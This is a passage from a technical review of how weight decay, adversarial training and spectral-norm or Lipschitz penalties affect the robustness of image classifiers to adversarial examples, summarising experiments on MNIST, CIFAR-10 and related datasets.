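Without batch normalization, weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a point. Galloway and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ for a linear model and reused it without tuning it for this network. On digits of 84 × 84 pixels, weight decay with $\lambda = 0.0225$ raised accuracy under attack from 47.6% to 87.9%. Enlarging the images made the network without decay easier to fool but had no visible effect on the one with decay.

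Rescaling the logits can't explain these gains, because it wouldn't move the decision boundary. The rounding problem that Croce and Hein described can't explain them either, because it would favour the network without decay. The main limitation is that the attack was small. Goodfellow and colleagues' attacks on MNIST shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, about eight times as much.

Weight decay also raised accuracy under attack by 58 points in a network with batch normalization. This result is more surprising, because batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights that feed into it. Galloway and colleagues point out that networks usually don't normalize every layer, so the penalty can still limit the logits through the other layers. In this network, only one of the two hidden layers was normalized. Even with weight decay, the network with batch normalization was easier to fool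 and less accurate on unaltered digits than the network with weight decay alone.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) offers indirect evidence that weight decay changes more than the scale of a network's outputs. The paper studies explanations, which are maps of how much each pixel contributed to the output. An attacker can sometimes change these maps greatly with a very small change to the image. In a convolutional network trained with five decay strengths, stronger decay kept the maps more highly correlated after such manipulation. Correlation ignores scale, so rescaling the maps would not have produced this result. Decay strengths $\lambda$ between 0.00005 and 0.005 gave much more stable explanations than no decay, with comparable accuracy. Above 0.01, accuracy dropped sharply. The experiment supports the idea that decay makes a network smoother, but it doesn't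 show that adversarial distances grow, because explanations can be stable when predictions are not.

### Colour photographs

Galloway and colleagues (2018) trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with about 185,000 weights and no batch normalization, once with weight decay of $\lambda = 0.001$ and once without decay. As the paper describes the procedure, both versions were trained for 50 ordinary epochs and then adversarially for 200 more, on PGD examples with changes of up to 8/255. The experiment therefore compares adversarial training with and without weight decay, and doesn't test weight decay on its own.

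Under a 20-step PGD attack, the network trained with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate for perturbations smaller than 16/255. The largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Beyond 16/255, the network without decay was more accurate, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. Below 16/255, the two networks lost accuracy at similar rates as perturbations grew, so part of the gain from decay may come from better accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

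Weight decay also helped against an attack that neither version was trained on, in which pixels swap places at random. The benefit appeared at every attack strength, most clearly when fewer than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the pixel values had moved. Random swapping does not use the network's gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot have distorted this comparison. But it is not a worst-case attack, so the result is only weak evidence about adversarial distance.

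The clearest negative results are in *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay* (2020), by Ziyin, Wang and colleagues. They attacked a two-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM and 20-step PGD. Networks trained with weight decay resisted the attacks about as well as networks with no penalty on MNIST, and less well on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result appears to contradict the 35-point gain in the 2019 study, which also used a small fully connected network. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since Ziyin and colleagues trained with Adam by default, and the same $\lambda$ can have quite different effects under Adam and SGD. But weight decay clearly had an effect in their set-up. When they gave 80% of the MNIST training images wrong labels, the network without a penalty memorised many of them and reached 36% test accuracy, compared with 87%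 for $\lambda = 0.005$. If the attacked networks had similar penalties, weight decay reduced memorisation without improving robustness, as one would expect if adversarial examples are not simply a form of overfitting.

The attack itself is another possible reason. Ziyin and colleagues used weight decay as a baseline for their own method, *volumization*, which pulls weights back only when they leave a chosen range. They observed that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of networks trained with volumization stopped falling once the perturbation size exceeded about 0.09, or 23/255. An attacker with a larger limit can use every smaller perturbation and many new ones, and with a large enough limit can replace the whole image. Accuracy that levels off well above zero is therefore a common sign that an attack has stopped working. The accuracy of the networks with weight decay kept falling under PGD. But if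 large logits also weakened the attack on the networks without a penalty, weight decay would look harmful when it was not. A test with Croce and Hein's scale-independent loss could settle this.

### Eighteen decay strengths on one network

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, ran a much finer comparison, with 18 values of $\lambda$ from 0.000001 to 0.01. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and averaged three runs per value. Their two attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and did not use the attacked network's gradients.

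In the *transfer attack*, the attacker makes adversarial examples for ten other networks and hopes that they also fool the target. In the *query attack*, the attacker repeatedly submits altered images to the target and uses its output scores to choose the next change, for up to 500 queries. This second attack, called Square Attack, is also part of AutoAttack. These are some of the accuracies for a single network:

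| Weight decay λ | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.00008 | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Zimmer and Karame conclude that stronger decay helps against query attacks and hurts against transfer attacks. For the single network, their results give little support to the claim about query attacks. They measured the same standard settings four times, because they also varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size in the same way. Accuracy under the query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% in these four measurements. The differences between values of $\lambda$ up to 0.004 are hardly any larger. Only the fall to 16% at the two highest values stands out, and there more decay went with less robustness.

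Their conclusion rests mainly on groups of networks that were each trained on a separate part of the data and made predictions by averaging their logits. With seven networks and a random division of the images, accuracy under the query attack rose from 34% at $\lambda = 0.000001$ to 48% at 0.001. This rise is well beyond the variation between repeated measurements, which ranged from 40% to 44% for the standard settings. But accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 14 points, from 74% to 88%. The share of initially correct images that survived the attack grew less, from about 46% to 55%. Raising $\lambda$ further to 0.01 reduced accuracy under attack to 39%, while accuracy on unaltered images was 87%. A moderate amount of decay was therefore best in this case, and much of its benefit came from the networks learning the task better.

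The differences in transfer are far too large to be noise, but they don't measure adversarial distance. The attacker's ten substitute networks were all trained with the standard settings, including $\lambda = 0.0005$. An attack prepared on them almost always succeeded against a target trained the same way, but succeeded less often against a target with much weaker decay. The target with weaker decay may be just as easy to fool with perturbations designed for it. An attacker who knew about the weaker decay could also use it to train the substitute networks.

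Zimmer and Karame attribute the contrast to smoothness. They argue that a smoother network takes larger perturbations to fool, which helps against direct queries. But smooth networks also tend to have similar gradients, so perturbations made for one are more likely to fool another. They draw partly on a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues of why attacks transfer. In their own measurements, the cosine between the target's and substitute's gradients had a median of about 0.25 at high learning rates and near 0 at low ones. They made these measurements for the learning rate, not for weight decay.

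Their mathematical argument also supports only part of this explanation. It uses an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers, with the curvature of the target's loss subtracted in the denominator. With everything else fixed, making the target less smooth therefore raises the bound. Less similar gradients lower it, so any protection against transfer has to come from the gradients.

### Choosing the attack and the measure

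Testing at a single perturbation size can completely hide the effect of weight decay. Su and colleagues used PGD, with the same 8/255 limit as Zimmer and Karame, to reduce a normally trained ResNet18 to zero accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zimmer and Karame's standard network probably kept 28% accuracy under the query attack more because the attack was limited to 500 queries than because the network was robust. Under a strong attack of this size, every version might score zero, even if weight decay had doubled the typical adversarial distance from 1/255 to 2/255. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image would show such a difference.

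Another option is to increase the perturbation size gradually and plot accuracy at every step. Galloway and colleagues (2018) recommend continuing at least until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and preferably to zero. This also exposes attacks that stop working partway. The reversal at 16/255 in their experiment shows that the ranking of two networks can depend on the perturbation size, so testing a single size is not enough.

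One-step attacks distort the comparison in a different way, because FGSM works best on a network that is nearly linear around the image. When Galloway and colleagues attacked their four-layer network with weight decay, many steps did little more damage than one. The extra steps did more damage against a much deeper, adversarially trained network. If weight decay makes a network more linear, testing with FGSM alone will make the network without decay look too robust by comparison.

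The comparison must also include accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat keeps its 10% accuracy under any attack. That is better than an ordinary ResNet18 does under PGD, but the classifier is useless. Very strong decay pushes a network towards this kind of constant output. Galloway and colleagues noticed a milder form of the same effect in small networks, where accuracy declined more gradually under PGD the worse the network fitted CIFAR-10. A slow decline therefore does not by itself show that a penalty has improved the decision boundary.

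### Why the gains on digits may not carry over

The large gains come from shallow networks on MNIST, and the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 are flat or negative. This fits Tanay and Griffin's observation that weight decay helps less as networks become more non-linear.

Batch normalization would produce a similar pattern. ResNet18 normalizes the output of nearly every convolutional layer, so the weight penalty can directly reduce the network's response to a changed pixel in only a few places. The networks in Galloway and colleagues' 2019 experiment normalized at most one hidden layer. The four-layer network that did benefit from decay on CIFAR-10 had no normalization, but it was also shallow and adversarially trained.

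A strong penalty may also reduce accuracy more on harder images. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the two-layer network lost half a percentage point of ordinary accuracy on MNIST, while Zimmer and Karame's ResNet-18 lost 16 points on CIFAR-10 compared with its standard setting. The same $\lambda$ is not an equally strong penalty in both networks, but decay was clearly interfering with learning in the ResNet-18 and still had not made it more robust to query-based attacks.

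These explanations are hard to separate because depth, normalization and the difficulty of the images all change between the experiments. Training one deep network with and without normalization, at several decay strengths, would separate the effect of normalization from that of depth. The experiments also include only fully connected and convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, usually combine layer normalization with decoupled weight decay, so the gains on MNIST and the lack of change for ResNet-18 may not apply to them.

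## What does weight decay add to adversarial training?

When networks train on adversarially altered photographs, the right amount of weight decay can raise robust accuracy by around five percentage points. This is probably partly because adversarial training overfits much more than ordinary training, and weight decay slows the overfitting.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, if training continues long after they fit the training set. Adversarially trained networks behave differently. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more units per layer) on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first drop, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a PGD attack of 8/255. By the end of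 training it managed only 48.6%, although its loss on attacked training images had kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*, and they found it on every dataset they tried:

| Images | L∞ attack | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

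Having too many weights doesn't seem to be the problem. A network twice as wide did better on CIFAR-10 both at its peak (58.2%) and at the end of training (51.2%), but its accuracy still fell 7 points from one to the other.

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Holding out 1,000 images was enough to recover almost all of the lost accuracy in a ResNet18.

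Rice and colleagues then tested whether a penalty on the weights could replace early stopping, which gave the ResNet18 a robust accuracy of 53.1%. With the best L1 penalty, robust accuracy peaked at 51.4% and ended at 47.0%. With the best L2 penalty, it peaked at 53.6% but ended at 44.8% according to the main text, or 48.6% according to the appendix. Much stronger penalties removed the accuracy gap between training and test images, but only because the network no longer fitted the training images well.

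Weight decay is a poor substitute for early stopping, and adding more of it to early stopping gained at most half a point. These results don't show whether some weight decay is better than none, because Rice and colleagues did not test a network without it. Their weakest L2 penalty was $\lambda = 0.0005$, already a common setting.

### From no decay to too much

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, did include that case. They adversarially trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with six decay strengths, used early stopping throughout, and tested the networks with a demanding combination of attacks at 8/255. They also repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled:

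| Weight decay λ | Unaltered images | Under attack | Under attack, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7% | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.00005 | 85.0% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| 0.0001 | 85.0% | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| 0.0005 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 0.001 | 85.2% | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.5% | 47.6% | 55.1% |

In training without extra images, removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points compared with the best setting. Weight decay values between 0.0001 and 0.001 gave similar results, with differences close to the roughly 0.2-point variation between repeated runs.

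Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 6 points over the same range. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, 58% were still classified correctly after it without decay, and 60% at $\lambda = 0.0005$. With the extra images, this share rose from 60% to 64%. Most of the benefit in the smaller dataset therefore came from classifying more unaltered images correctly. But that improvement could also be a result of robust overfitting. If a network without decay starts to overfit sooner, early stopping selects an earlier epoch, when the network has also learned less about unaltered images.

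### A hidden variable in comparisons of defences

A difference of a few points is as large as the improvement that many new defences offer. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues then retrained standard adversarial training and TRADES with different values. These are the robust accuracies of a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

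| Method | λ = 0.0002 | λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES is about two points better than standard adversarial training when both use the same weight decay. But standard adversarial training with $\lambda = 0.0005$ beats TRADES with $\lambda = 0.0002$, the value in the original TRADES code, so comparing these two networks would favor the wrong method. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also improved two faster forms of adversarial training, by 1.1 and 1.4 points.

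At $\lambda = 0.0001$, standard training reached only 46.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 86% for all three values, so the gain was in robustness rather than general accuracy. Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between 0.0001 and 0.0005 on CIFAR-10 alone. Both groups kept the best epoch, so early stopping doesn't explain the disagreement. They used networks of different depths and different learning-rate schedules, but neither study isolates the cause.

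The best value also depends on the network's design. When Pang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with certain other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, a weight decay of 0.0005 made the network much worse, and they had to reduce it tenfold.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed $\lambda$ has to suit all of training, even though the gradient of the loss changes a great deal. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found that small values let the network overfit to attacked images and large values stopped it from fitting them. Their method instead varies $\lambda$ to keep the ratio between the weight decay and the loss gradient constant in each update.

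With step size $\eta$, loss gradient $g_t$ and weights $w_t$, an ordinary update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t - \eta\lambda w_t$$

The loss moves the weights by $\eta\|g_t\|$ and the decay moves them by $\eta\lambda\|w_t\|$. Requiring the second distance to be a constant fraction $\rho$ of the first gives

$$\lambda_t = \rho\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Each training step then works as follows:

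1. Attack the current batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked versions.
2. Divide the length of this gradient by the length of the weight vector and multiply by $\rho$ to get $\lambda_t$.
3. Smooth the result by adding 90% of the new value to 10% of the previous average.
4. Update the weights with the smoothed value, treating it as a fixed number.

For example, if $\rho = 0.022$, the gradient has length 1 and the weights have length 10, then the decay strength is 0.0022 and the decay term has length 0.022. If the weights shrink to length 5 and the gradient stays the same, the decay strength doubles and the term still has length 0.022. Under ordinary decay, the term would have halved. The adaptive rule therefore keeps shrinking weights that are already small, and its effect weakens only when the gradient becomes small.

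Ghiasi and colleagues compared the two forms of decay on six datasets. They tuned both, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed version, and used early stopping. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Images | Best fixed decay | Best adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 16.7% | 19.7% |
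| SVHN | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered images also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points. Such gains are unusual for a method that improves robustness.

The CIFAR-10 gain is less impressive next to other results. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% with the same network design and ordinary fixed decay, under attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images, used a weaker attack during training, and lowered the learning rate gradually, which Rice and colleagues had found produces less robust networks than a sudden drop. The adaptive rule may therefore mostly compensate for a training set-up that works poorly with fixed decay. Combining it with the best fixed-decay set-up would show whether it adds anything.

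On CIFAR-10, the norm of the weights fell from 35.6 to 7.1 with the adaptive rule. This doesn't make the network five times smoother, because Wide ResNets use batch normalization. If the normalized layers shrank in proportion, their effective learning rate would be 25 times higher at the same step size, which may be part of how adaptive decay works.

### Why a perfect fit can be fragile

Linear models give a clearer reason not to fit the training data exactly. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied regression problems in which every training label is exactly right. The true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and there are more inputs than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Without a penalty, gradient descent finds the smallest of these. Adding a *ridge* penalty (the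 squared L2 penalty in linear regression) makes the weights smaller still, but they no longer fit the data perfectly.

The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. Let $P$ be the error along the direction of the true weights, and $O$ the length of the part at right angles to them. The attacker may change an input by up to $\varepsilon$ in the L2 norm, but only in directions that leave the true answer the same. The attack therefore exploits only the second kind of error, and can move a prediction by $\varepsilon O$. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the average squared error under attack is

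$$P^2 + O^2 + \varepsilon^2 O^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;O\sqrt{P^2 + O^2}$$

Without an attack, only $P^2 + O^2$ remains, and both errors count equally. Under attack, $O$ counts for more. A ridge penalty increases $P$, because it shrinks the useful part of the weights, but it reduces $O$. If true weights have length 1, there are twice as many inputs as examples and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the formulas for very large problems give:

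| Ridge penalty λ | P² | O² | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

In this example, a small penalty makes ordinary predictions slightly worse and predictions under attack slightly better, even though there is no noise to overfit. A penalty of 1 already does more harm than good.

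Donhauser and colleagues trained this regression model on unaltered inputs because the usual L2 adversarial training already prevents a perfect fit and so acts much like a ridge penalty. A linear classifier in high dimensions, however, can correctly classify every attacked training example, so they trained logistic regression on examples under L∞ attack, again with correct labels. They proved that some ridge penalty gives lower robust error than none. In simulations with eight times as many input features as examples, both the penalty and early stopping reduced the error with and without an attack. This is the closest linear counterpart to robust overfitting in a deep network.

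Noisy labels cause a further problem for every method that fits the training data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) considers smooth functions observed with random noise. A model that fits the data exactly has to pass through the noisy value at each training input. It can do so with very narrow spikes, which hardly affect its average error on new inputs. But an attacker can move a new input onto a nearby spike, and will choose the one with the largest noise.

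More data can then make the model less robust. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a single training point within the attacker's reach typically has an error of about 0.7. With 100 points in reach, the largest error is typically about 2.7. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". They proved that no method that fits the training data exactly can achieve the best possible rate of robust error, but a method that leaves large enough training errors can. Weight decay is one way to leave such errors, though the theorem isn't specific to it.

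### The shape of the penalty

For a linear classifier, the natural penalty against an L∞ attack is the dual norm, L1. Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the robust error of adversarially trained linear classifiers with a penalty on $\sum_i |w_i|^r$, choosing the best penalty strength for each $r$. They assumed Gaussian inputs and as many training examples as input dimensions. With no attack, $r = 2$ was best. As the L∞ attack grew stronger, the best $r$ fell smoothly towards 1, so neither L1 nor L2 was optimal for attacks of medium strength.

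They also split robust error into mistakes the classifier makes even without an attack and mistakes it makes only under attack. When data were very scarce, the L1 penalty almost eliminated the second kind, but the L2 penalty did not.

The L1 advantage did not carry over to deep networks in the only direct comparison here. Rice and colleagues found that the L1 penalty gave a lower peak robust accuracy than L2 (51.4% compared with 53.6%), even though the attack was L∞. One reason may be that the penalty acts on the weights of every layer, while the dual-norm argument applies directly only to those of the first layer, which multiply the pixels.

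### Explaining the gain in deep networks

The best-supported explanation is that weight decay limits overfitting to attacked training images. Networks with weaker decay overfitted more in the learning curves of both Pang and colleagues and Ghiasi and colleagues. Pang and colleagues also saw them learn faster at first and start to overfit sooner. Decay still helped networks trained with early stopping, which already avoids the late decline in robustness, so preventing that decline can't be its only benefit. When Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, $\lambda = 0.0005$ was still the most robust setting. Perhaps slower overfitting also gives a network more time to learn useful features before its robustness peaks.

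Another possible explanation is that weight decay flattens the loss over the weights. Several methods that aim for flatness improve robustness. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to counter robust overfitting by adding smoothing during adversarial training. According to Gowal and colleagues, that paper found that averaging a network's weights over the course of training helps, and argued that it does so by flattening the loss. In Gowal and colleagues' own tests, weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to as much as 52.3%. These results don't show that weight decay works in the same way.

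One set of results suggests that weight decay and seeking flat regions of the loss are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues tried an optimiser designed to find such regions. With a fixed decay of 0.0005 it made no difference, and robust accuracy stayed at 22.5%. Robust accuracy reached 26.4% with a retuned fixed decay of about 0.0028, and 29.5% with adaptive decay. Seeking flatness thus helped only when combined with suitable decay. The runs with this optimiser were half as long, so the comparison with the earlier figures is not exact.

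The original claim would attribute the gain to wider gaps between class clusters. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who plotted cross-sections of the decision boundary around individual images, using one direction found by PGD and one random direction. The region of correct predictions was wider with $\lambda = 0.0005$ than with weaker decay. This wider margin in pixel space supports the claim that weight decay makes adversarially trained networks more robust, but it doesn't show whether the features formed tighter clusters.

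In their comparisons of weight decay, Rice, Gowal, Pang, Ghiasi and their colleagues report accuracy, losses and in some cases weight size, but not the spread or spacing of features. Su and colleagues found that ordinary and adversarially trained networks can have nearly identical training clusters, which is a reason to doubt that clusters explain the gain. A direct test would measure the clusters of attacked test images at each decay strength and check whether they tighten more than the change in the number of errors alone would explain.

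## Do penalties on each layer's amplification work better?

Penalties on each layer's amplification limit how much a network magnifies perturbations more directly than weight decay does, and in experiments they have usually made networks somewhat harder to fool. If a network has a hard limit on amplification, a short calculation can also prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a given prediction. However, these networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, and the guarantees cover only small perturbations.

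### Shrinking one singular value instead of all of them

Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix, although only the largest one limits how far the layer can stretch a change in its input. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed penalising only that one. For weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_n$, they add to the loss

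$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\|W_l\|_2^2$$

where $\|W_l\|_2$ is the spectral norm. Take a layer with the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

It triples the first coordinate and halves the second, so its singular values are 3 and 0.5. Suppose a penalty acts on this matrix alone, with no loss pulling the other way, until the largest singular value has come down to 1. Four penalties from this literature give different results:

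| What the penalty charges for | Common name | Singular values at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared singular values | Weight decay | 1 and 0.17 |
| Largest squared singular value | Spectral norm penalty | 1 and 0.5 |
| Distance of each squared singular value from 1 | Parseval penalty | 1 and 1 |
| Sum of singular values | Nuclear norm penalty | 1 and 0 |

Weight decay removes two thirds of the signal in the second coordinate, even though that coordinate did not threaten robustness, while the spectral norm penalty leaves it unchanged. Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking all directions, as weight decay does, can lose important information about the input.

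Cisse and colleagues introduced *Parseval networks* in 2017 as a defence against adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives the Parseval penalty as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, where $\beta$ is the strength and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all singular values of $W$ equal 1, so it raises small singular values as well as lowering large ones. Making them exactly 1 after every training step would take too much computation, so Parseval networks only come close, and the penalty does not guarantee a particular Lipschitz constant.

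The nuclear norm penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value and so removes the small ones first. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, use it to make networks easier to compress. They also report that it makes networks more robust to wrong training labels. After they randomly replaced 60% of the labels in a small MNIST training set, networks trained with their method were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test digits than networks trained with ordinary weight decay. This is little evidence of robustness to adversarial examples, since Ziyin and colleagues found that a penalty can prevent a network from memorising wrong labels without making it harder to attack.

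### Estimating the largest singular value

Computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would be slow. Yoshida and Miyato use *power iteration*, which needs only multiplications by the matrix. It starts from a random vector $v$ of length 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Compute $u = Wv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate of the largest singular value.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new $v$.

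Each round stretches the component of $v$ along the strongest direction more than the others, so $v$ soon points almost entirely in that direction. For the matrix above, starting with equal coordinates, the estimates are 2.15, 2.999 and 3.000. With $u$ also rescaled to length 1, the gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\sigma uv^\top$, where $\sigma$ is the estimate. In the example, the gradient's only non-zero entry is in the top left corner, so a training step shrinks the 3 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged.

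The weights change little from one training step to the next, so the algorithm can reuse the last $v$. Yoshida and Miyato found that one round per step is enough.

Their treatment of convolutional layers is less exact. They arrange the weights into a matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's spectral norm, which can differ from the layer's true amplification. Suppose a layer has one input channel, one output channel and a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3. The matrix is then a single row of nine entries with Euclidean length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. But the layer turns a uniform image of brightness 0.1 into one of brightness 0.3, except near the edges, so it can amplify a change threefold.

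Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images, where the spectral norm penalty did not always beat weight decay. With 64 images per training step, each penalty was more accurate in two of four combinations of network and dataset. With 4,096 images per step, the spectral norm penalty was more accurate in all four. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 69.7% with the spectral norm penalty and 67.1% with weight decay.

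### Leaving out the last layer

Yang and colleagues tested how a version of this penalty affects adversarial distance. They penalise the largest singular value of every layer except the last. The size of the last layer's weights cancels out in their feature-gap bound, so shrinking those weights cannot improve the guarantee. They also exclude that layer because engineers often replace it when they reuse a trained network for another task, so only the earlier layers can carry robustness over to the new task.

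They measured distances with the Tangent Attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that alters the network's prediction. The attack uses only the classes the network predicts for altered images, so vanishing gradients can't distort its results.

Their simplest test was XOR, a toy problem with four points at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, where the class depends on whether the two signs match. They trained networks with eight hidden units and switched on the penalty for the last 30% of training. The decision boundary moved away from the points when the penalty excluded the last layer, but it hardly changed when the penalty covered all layers, because the penalty then mostly shrank the last layer and failed to control the first.

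Shrinking the last layer easily lowers the penalty but only rescales the logits. Excluding that layer from the penalty prevents this, though the layer can still grow to compensate for a smaller first layer. Yang and colleagues saw this growth, but the decision boundary also changed visibly, so rescaling wasn't the only effect.

On images, they report the following effects of their penalty relative to training without a spectral penalty:

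| Task | Accuracy | Average adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Slightly lower | Larger |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Higher | Larger |
| CIFAR-10, features learned without labels | Slightly higher | Slightly larger |
| ImageNet features adapted to CIFAR-10 | 96%, a loss of 0.2 points | Much larger |
| ImageNet features adapted to dogs, flowers or indoor scenes | About 2 points lower | About 10% larger |

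On MNIST, penalising every layer except the last reduced accuracy less and increased distance more than penalising all layers. Yang and colleagues then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression. The network was still more robust than one trained without the penalty, and it no longer lost accuracy. The features therefore retained the protection, though the logistic regression had its own L2 penalty, which acts more strongly when features are small and may have contributed to the robustness.

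The advantage of leaving out the last layer nearly disappeared in ResNet18, where both versions of the penalty gave similar accuracy and distances. One would expect this if the last layer is one of two in the small networks but one of eighteen here. ResNet18 also uses batch normalization, which the penalty's derivation does not cover. Most of the gain came from images initially closest to the boundary, which is useful because an attacker can change those most easily.

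When networks trained on ImageNet were adapted to CIFAR-10, the most robust ones had the penalty during the original training but not during adaptation. Adding it during adaptation usually reduced robustness.

These experiments don't show much about how the penalty compares with weight decay. Yang and colleagues ran the XOR comparison both with weight decay of 0.0001 and without it and drew the same conclusion, so their penalty doesn't need weight decay to work. On the image tasks, they always trained with weight decay of 0.0001. The gains there came on top of weak weight decay, and stronger decay might have achieved some of them.

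### From a penalty to a proof

A penalty competes with the training loss, so nobody knows in advance how much amplification will remain. The alternative is to restrict the network to weight matrices that cannot stretch a vector. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called *1-Lipschitz*.

Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm limits its amplification to 1, but it also shrinks the smaller singular values, as weight decay does. For example, singular values of 3 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.17. Most recent designs use *orthogonal* matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, so they rotate or reflect the input and preserve every distance. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, which removes the slack in the product bound that arises when layers stretch different directions.

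Some designs compute an orthogonal matrix from freely adjustable numbers. Others, such as LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), start with orthogonal matrices and use training steps that keep them orthogonal. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move values to neighbouring positions without changing them. Its non-linear step takes the absolute value of some units, so it doesn't set half of its inputs to zero as a ReLU does.

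With the Lipschitz constant known, the margin guarantee becomes a *certificate* that takes one pass through the network to compute. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a logit of 1.9 and the best rival 1.5. The guaranteed L2 distance is

$$\frac{1.9 - 1.5}{\sqrt{2}\times 1} \approx 0.283$$

This is just over 72/255, a standard test size, but the certificate covers only tiny perturbations. An attacker who spreads an L2 change of 72/255 evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can shift each value by only about 1.3/255.

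A margin of 0.4 would be very small for an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, yet an adversarial example lay about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Fooling the 1-Lipschitz network would therefore take a perturbation at least three times larger than the one that fooled the ResNet, even though its margin was thirty times smaller.

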